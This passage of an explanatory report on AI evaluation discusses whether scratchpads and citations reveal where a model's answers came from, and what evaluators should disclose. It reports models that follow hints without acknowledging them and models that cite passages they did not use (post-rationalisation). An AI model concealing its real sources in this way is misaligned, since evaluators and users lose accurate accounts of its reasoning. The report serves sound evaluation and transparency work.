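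In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of scratchpads but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An evaluator who sees only the answers should therefore not expect the model to mention a leak.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them still followed simple hints without acknowledgement, at rates 3 to 38 percentage points higher than chance would explain.

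*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a scratchpad can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That may be right if the question is whether the written steps contributed to the answer. The omission still matters for tracing sources, because a reader can't tell from the scratchpad that the hint played a part. A mention of the hint is good evidence that the model read it, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

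### Citations that are correct but unfaithful

A citation can point to a page that fully supports the answer even though the model took nothing from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, therefore distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation that links statement s to document a is faithful if

- document a is among those the model retrieved,
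- a supports s, and
- a had a causal effect on s.

A correct citation has to meet only the second condition, which is the one most automatic checks test. If a model answers from its training data and then finds a passage that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The citation for "Oasis" in the tagged transcript may be an example.

They looked for signs of it in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to a passage that did not support the claim, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

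These figures lack a control, because the model might have cited some of the passages without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and subtracted the rate without it:

effect of the phrase = P(cites the passage | phrase added) − P(cites the passage | no phrase)

For passages that the model had already cited elsewhere, the uncorrected rates were 79% to 90%, compared with 100% without the phrase, because the researchers had selected passages that the model cited. A stricter count, which included only citations attached to the same claim, gave an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.

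For relevant passages that the model had not cited for the claim, the effect was 14.0 and 14.8 points on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1 on a third and 2.9 on a set of web texts. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

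The experiment shows that matching words in a passage can lead a model to cite it. It is weaker evidence that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read the answer in the article and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage does contain the words, so a model told to cite its passages could be following instructions.

### Changing the cited fact

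Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test a claim's source directly by using counterfactual context. They replace a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and classify a claim as coming from memory if the model still gives the original value.

In six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation, about the same rate as for claims from the passages.

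These rates depend on how the passages are altered. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory for 4.6% of claims when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and for 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. An early version of the experiment left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could read the right year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. An evaluator who alters the Boardwalk page should therefore check its title as well.

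Abbas and colleagues also tried a standard automatic check, which uses another model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. It could not distinguish claims made from memory from other claims, even when it read only the cited passage. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its memory. This fits ordinary use but not this experiment, because the researchers had removed the original date from every passage. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claim's date for none of the 35 claims from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. The checking model missed the contradiction, which a search for the date would have caught. Neither check would work with unaltered pages that agree with the model's memory.

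### Removing passages and measuring the change

Instead of trusting the model's citations, an evaluator can compute which parts of the context affected its answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this contributive attribution, as opposed to corroborative attribution, which finds passages that support a statement whether or not the model used them. Their method extends the earlier comparison with and without a page to many parts of the context at once:

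1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences, and keep the model's original answer fixed.
2. Create random versions of the context, leaving each part in or out with equal probability.
3. For each version, compute the probability p that the model would give the original answer, and convert it to log-odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)].
4. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds from the parts left in:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

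Here vᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 otherwise, and d is the number of parts. The weight wᵢ is the part's score, and b estimates the log-odds with no context. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero, since only a few sentences usually matter. This reduces the number of versions needed. In one example, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Suppose a page about the Boardwalk has three sentences. Sentence A names Oasis as the band that played its first gig there, B gives the club's city as Manchester, and C gives its opening hours. The probabilities below are invented, and C does not affect them.

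| Sentences present | Probability of "Oasis" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| B only | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| A only | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| A and B | 0.964 | 3.30 |

Adding A raises the log-odds by about 4.4 whether or not B is present, and adding B raises them by about 1.1. These increases are the scores for A and B, while C scores 0 and b is −2.2. LASSO would shrink the scores slightly. The sentence that names the band (A) contributed most, but the mention of Manchester (B) also helped.

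Removing random combinations of sentences is useful when the context repeats itself. Suppose two sentences both name Oasis, and either one is enough to raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.90. Removing one sentence at a time would leave the probability at 0.90, so both would score 0. But a quarter of the random versions leave out both sentences, so an ordinary linear fit gives each a score of 2.2.

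The scores can still mislead if the model already knows the fact. In the earlier example of a page that raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.98, the page's score is about 1.7, higher than B's score above. Only b, which is 2.2 here, reflects what the model already knew, so an evaluator should report it along with the scores.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite to attribute a statement to no part of the context if the model drew on its training. Abbas and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-7B, using the labels they got from altering dates. ContextCite's AUC for telling claims made from memory apart from claims based on the passages was 0.507, close to chance. They conclude that removing a passage measures how much it contributes to an answer, not where the answer came from.

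Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed date with and without the passages gave a better signal, with an average AUC of 0.79 across the six models. However, this comparison mostly measures what the model knew. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original date for 220 claims without any passages, but when given the altered passages, it followed them on 191 of those claims.

Scratchpads can also hide a page's influence from these methods. When ContextCite scores a statement, it keeps all the text the model wrote earlier. If the model has already copied "Oasis" from a page into its scratchpad, it can read the name there, so removing the page may barely change the final answer. The evaluator should instead score the first mention of the name. In the tagged transcript, that mention is in entry 3, before the search, so the page cannot have caused it. To find out whether the final answer depended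 on the page, the evaluator would have to change entry 5 and regenerate everything after it.

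## What evaluators should disclose

CAISI once ran the coding test SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not make clear which set-up to use, and CAISI learned of the difference only by reading transcripts the others had posted. Anyone who saw only the scores would have unknowingly compared results from two different tests. Even if an evaluator carefully traces answers to their sources, readers can't use that work unless the evaluator reports what the model could read alongside the result.

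### What current guidance asks for

NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide called AI 800-2 in January 2026. Its center CAISI, now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, helped write it. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and mainly addresses technical staff who test AI systems. The comment period ended in March, and international guidance issued in July still cited the draft. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft says evaluators should consider publishing results for each question as well as averages, and should qualify their claims. It classes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

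The July guidance, *Best Practice*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* asks evaluators to report the reasoning effort they set, meaning how much the model may write in its scratchpad. They should also document the sampling settings, the company that served the model, and whether the model's safeguards were on. It tells them to keep the prompt templates and full logs of what the model read, wrote and did, but it does not tell them to publish the logs. It does not cover tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It therefore gives the least advice on search agents, whose sources are the hardest to control.

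The network also advises evaluators who adjust their prompts to do so on questions that don't count towards the final score. This is sensible, but readers also need to see the prompts, because prompts tuned this way for BERT still reflected common answers.

Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by one of the network's members. The post calls for evaluators to share the model's version and settings, including the system and user prompts in its context. CAISI goes further and encourages evaluators to share transcripts. Those who can't could share a representative sample, or at least describe the configuration and how they checked the transcripts for cheating.

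*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol in which evaluators set their goals, design the test and register a plan before running the test, then report and justify any departures from the plan. This kind of registration comes from fields such as medicine, where registering a trial in advance makes it harder to hide unwelcome results. In a search test, the plan could state which sites to block and how to rescore leaked answers, so that nobody chooses these rules after seeing which ones give the best score.

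Only some of these items help a reader work out where an answer came from.

| Item | Who asks for it | What it reveals about the source of answers |
|---|---|---|
| System and user prompts | ISED | Whether the prompt contained hints or answers |
| Internet access and other permissions | CAISI | Whether outside pages could reach the model |
| Reasoning effort | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Roughly how much text of its own the model could use |
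| Transcripts | CAISI | When each name or fact first appeared |
| Method of transcript review | CAISI | How likely the evaluator was to notice a leak |
| Results for each question | NIST | Which answers changed when the available material changed |
| Sampling settings, provider, safeguards | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Very little, though they can change the score |

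### What published results leave out

Practice falls well short of this guidance. For *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and type of score, and checked each group for the few settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of groups. For tests of agents, every group lacked a description of the evaluation plan and its limits.

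Where developers and outside parties had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside parties. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers collected results from databases and leaderboards and could have missed settings that a developer stated only in a long PDF.

The check is also too lenient in one respect. Its basic settings are the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and the maximum length of an answer, so an evaluator could report both without disclosing that the model had web search. Such omissions might help explain why scores from different organisations often disagree. Reuel and colleagues found differences above their 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure.

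Developers usually publish their own results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Carro and colleagues looked at recent cards from some of the largest developers and found very little about why the developers had chosen their benchmarks, whether they had run others without reporting them, or whether the test questions overlapped with the training data. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for reporting results, adds that model releases often name a benchmark without stating what it is meant to measure.

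Short labels leave out a lot about how a model was tested. A reader can't tell from "no tools" whether the model had a scratchpad, or from "with tools" whether it had a search engine, a calculator or both. "Thinking", which appears beside some models in the FACTS results, records a setting, not what the model did. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models on cybersecurity tasks. It had set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model, but two models from one developer hardly reasoned at all. Another model refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts, so its low score partly reflected refusals. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may follow the setting better, but an evaluator can easily check by counting the tokens.

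Evaluators can provide fuller labels. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, reports how many BrowseComp answers the company's reviewers flagged and explains how the company rescored them.

### A disclosure record

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 short factual questions under three conditions: with the question alone, with a scratchpad, and with a scratchpad and web search. The record below, which uses invented figures, would fit on one page.

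| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question-only score | 40 of 100. No scratchpad, tools, worked examples or answer options; one attempt per question |
| Score with scratchpad | 55 of 100. Reasoning effort "high"; the model wrote a median of 600 tokens before answering |
| Score with search | 80 of 100. Same reasoning setting, live web, search engine and dates of the run stated |
| Material supplied by the scaffold | System prompt printed in full; in the search run, also the date and an automatic "please continue" message |
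| Blocked sites | Hugging Face and two sites known to host copies of the questions |
| Flagged runs and rescoring | A reviewing model flagged seven answers in the search run, and a person confirmed that five came from leaks. Score if all five count as wrong: 75. Score after rerunning those five with the leaking pages blocked: 77 |
| Who could read the scratchpad | The evaluator, in full. The grader saw only final answers. The model could not reread scratchpads from earlier turns |
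| Results by question | A file showing right or wrong for each question number in each run |

The scaffold field matters even when the evaluator wrote no hints. In UK AISI's tests, whenever the model wrote something without calling a tool, the software inserted a message telling it to proceed. The message had the user role, although no user had written it. That message was harmless, but a scaffold on HAL's programming leaderboard inserted full solutions, and the leaderboard's readers had no scaffold field to check.

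The scratchpad field has to say who can read the scratchpad, including the grader and the model itself in later turns. A grader who sees it may give credit for a name that the model considered and then dropped. UK AISI's scaffold passed earlier messages back to the model but left out its reasoning, so a fact that the model recalled in one turn was gone in the next unless it had repeated the fact outside its reasoning. Two evaluators could both report "scratchpad on" even if only one of them passed the reasoning back to the model.

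A count of leaks means little without an estimate of how many the reviewer misses. If this reviewer catches about 83% of them, as Wang and colleagues' judge did on one test, five confirmed leaks suggest about six in total. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with UK AISI on how to build and validate such reviewers, and the network also advises checking them against human labels on a representative sample. The record should include the result of that check.

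### What each score supports

| Figure | What an evaluator can claim | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | The model can answer 40 of these questions immediately, with this wording | That it has not stored the other 60 facts |
| 55 | It can produce 55 answers from the question and its own reasoning | That it has stored 55 separate facts, since it may have inferred or guessed some |
| 80 | The model and its search tool gave 80 correct answers, leaks included | That the system would do as well on questions nobody has leaked |
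| 75 | It gave 75 correct answers for which the reviewers confirmed no leak | That it found 75 answers by searching |

Someone who holds the weights-only view would quote the 40, and someone who holds the output view would quote the 55. On the system view, the right figure is between 75 and 80, and the evaluator should give the rescoring rule with it. An evaluator who holds the activations view would need another field for the probe's candidate answers and question format.

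ISED also calls for confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, the range to expect on other, similar questions. The same calculation gives 31% to 50% for the question-only score and 45% to 64% for the score with a scratchpad. Because these ranges overlap, a reader might conclude that the scratchpad made no clear difference.

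That conclusion would be a mistake here, because both runs used the same questions. Suppose the file of results shows that the scratchpad corrected 21 answers and spoiled 6. If the scratchpad made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 6 times in 1,000. The file also shows that the model answered 61 questions correctly in at least one run (the original 40 plus the 21 corrected). A privacy auditor who wants to know what the model can reveal would care most about the 61, which neither score shows.

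### Why subtracting the scores misleads

It is tempting to take 55 from 80 and conclude that search supplied 25 answers and memory the rest. But the difference between two scores is only a net change:

80 − 55 = (answers that search corrected) − (answers that search spoiled)

The same two scores could come from 25 corrected answers and none spoiled, or from as many as 45 corrected and 20 spoiled. The results by question show which happened:

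| | Right with search | Wrong with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 43 | 12 | 55 |
| Wrong without search | 37 | 8 | 45 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Search corrected 37 answers and spoiled 12. Suppose four of the five leaked answers are among the 37 and the fifth is among the 43. The 80 correct answers then divide into three groups:

- 33 that the model got right only with search, and without a known leak
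- 42 that it got right both ways, so the source could be memory, a page or both
- 5 that came from leaks

An evaluator who removed the leaks and then subtracted would get 75 − 55 = 20, well short of 33. Subtraction would also hide the 12 spoiled answers. The model could produce these facts, but a misleading page or a search that found no confirmation may have spoiled its answers. An auditor who saw only the search run would record all 12 facts as missing.

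Some of the 33 may not be due to search either. Princeton researchers report that agents often get different results on the same task under identical conditions, so they ran each task five times. Suppose our evaluator repeats the scratchpad run without search and the model scores 55 again, but with eight answers newly right and eight newly wrong. Changes of that size can then happen by chance, so perhaps eight of the 37 corrections and eight of the 12 spoiled answers have nothing to do with search. Several runs per condition would give a better estimate of the effect of search.

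To find the source of the 42 answers the model got right both with and without the pages, the evaluator would have to alter the pages and ask again.

### Sharing evidence without leaking the test

Evaluators with private tests have good reason not to publish transcripts, because transcripts contain the questions and often the answers, and could contaminate later tests. ISED argues that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of their questions to reduce this risk substantially, because developers can use any released questions to generate similar training data.

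CAISI's suggestion of a representative sample is a reasonable compromise, but such a sample may miss rare events. If the evaluator published a random 20 of the 100 search transcripts, the sample would have about a 32% chance of containing none of the five leaks. A reader could then easily conclude that there were no leaks.

Much of the record, however, can be published without revealing the test's wording. The results file needs only question numbers, along with the scores, settings and number of leaks. The evaluator could publish these and show the flagged transcripts to a trusted outside body. ISED recommends a similar arrangement, with different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. For tests about weapons or cyberattacks, it advises describing how the evaluator built and validated the questions without releasing them. Outsiders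 then have to trust the body that saw the evidence, but that is still better than relying on the evaluator alone.

The list of blocked sites is a small exception, since people could use it to find copies of the test. An evaluator could publish the number and type of sites and give the addresses only to the trusted body.

### When the developer hides the scratchpad

Some developers return only a summary of a model's scratchpad, or nothing at all, so an outside evaluator may be unable to complete the record. This doesn't affect the scores or the question-by-question comparison. The evaluator can still log the searches and the pages they returned, and can often report how many reasoning tokens the model used.

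A hidden scratchpad makes it harder to trace individual facts to their source. If the model first produced a name there, the visible record may show it first on a web page, and a grader would wrongly credit the page. Search queries sometimes reveal that the model already had the name, as "Oasis first gig Boardwalk" did in the tagged transcript, but a query such as "Boardwalk Manchester first gigs" would not have.

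A summary of the scratchpad carries a different risk, because it may omit the name that matters. The record should therefore state whether evaluators had access to the full text, a summary, a token count or nothing. Even the full text has limited value, because scratchpads often fail to mention hints that changed the answer.

### What it costs

Small organisations may not be able to do all of this. The network accepts that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and it leaves open which practices they should put first. ISED thinks the amount of disclosure should depend on a system's risk and potential impact.

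Most of the record takes little work to produce, though, because an evaluator already has the prompts, the settings, the list of blocked sites and the marks for each question, and only has to save them in a usable form. Reuel and colleagues warn that forms which people must fill in by hand have not been widely adopted, so they extract the information automatically instead. Evaluation software that logs each run could fill in most of the fields automatically too.

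The main expenses are extra runs and transcript review. A question-only run costs little because the model writes a short answer and uses no tools. Transcript review costs more, and added about a third to Wang and colleagues' bill. An evaluator with little money could reasonably start by publishing the settings and the results by question, then add a question-only run if the claim is about knowledge. They could review every transcript only when a few leaks could change the conclusion, such as when two models score 80 and 78.

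### When disclosure is not enough

A critic could say that this detail leaves the main question unanswered, because the source of 42 answers is still unknown even after the evaluator has disclosed everything about the search run. On this view, evaluators should spend their effort on keeping outside material away from the model.

The critic is right about claims concerning memory, which need a closed-book test however fully the evaluator describes the search run.

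But readers also need disclosure to judge whether the exclusion worked. If it failed, they would not know without the record that the score needed correcting. If they learn that five of 80 correct answers came from leaks, they can work out that the score is at least 75 and decide whether that is good enough for their purpose.
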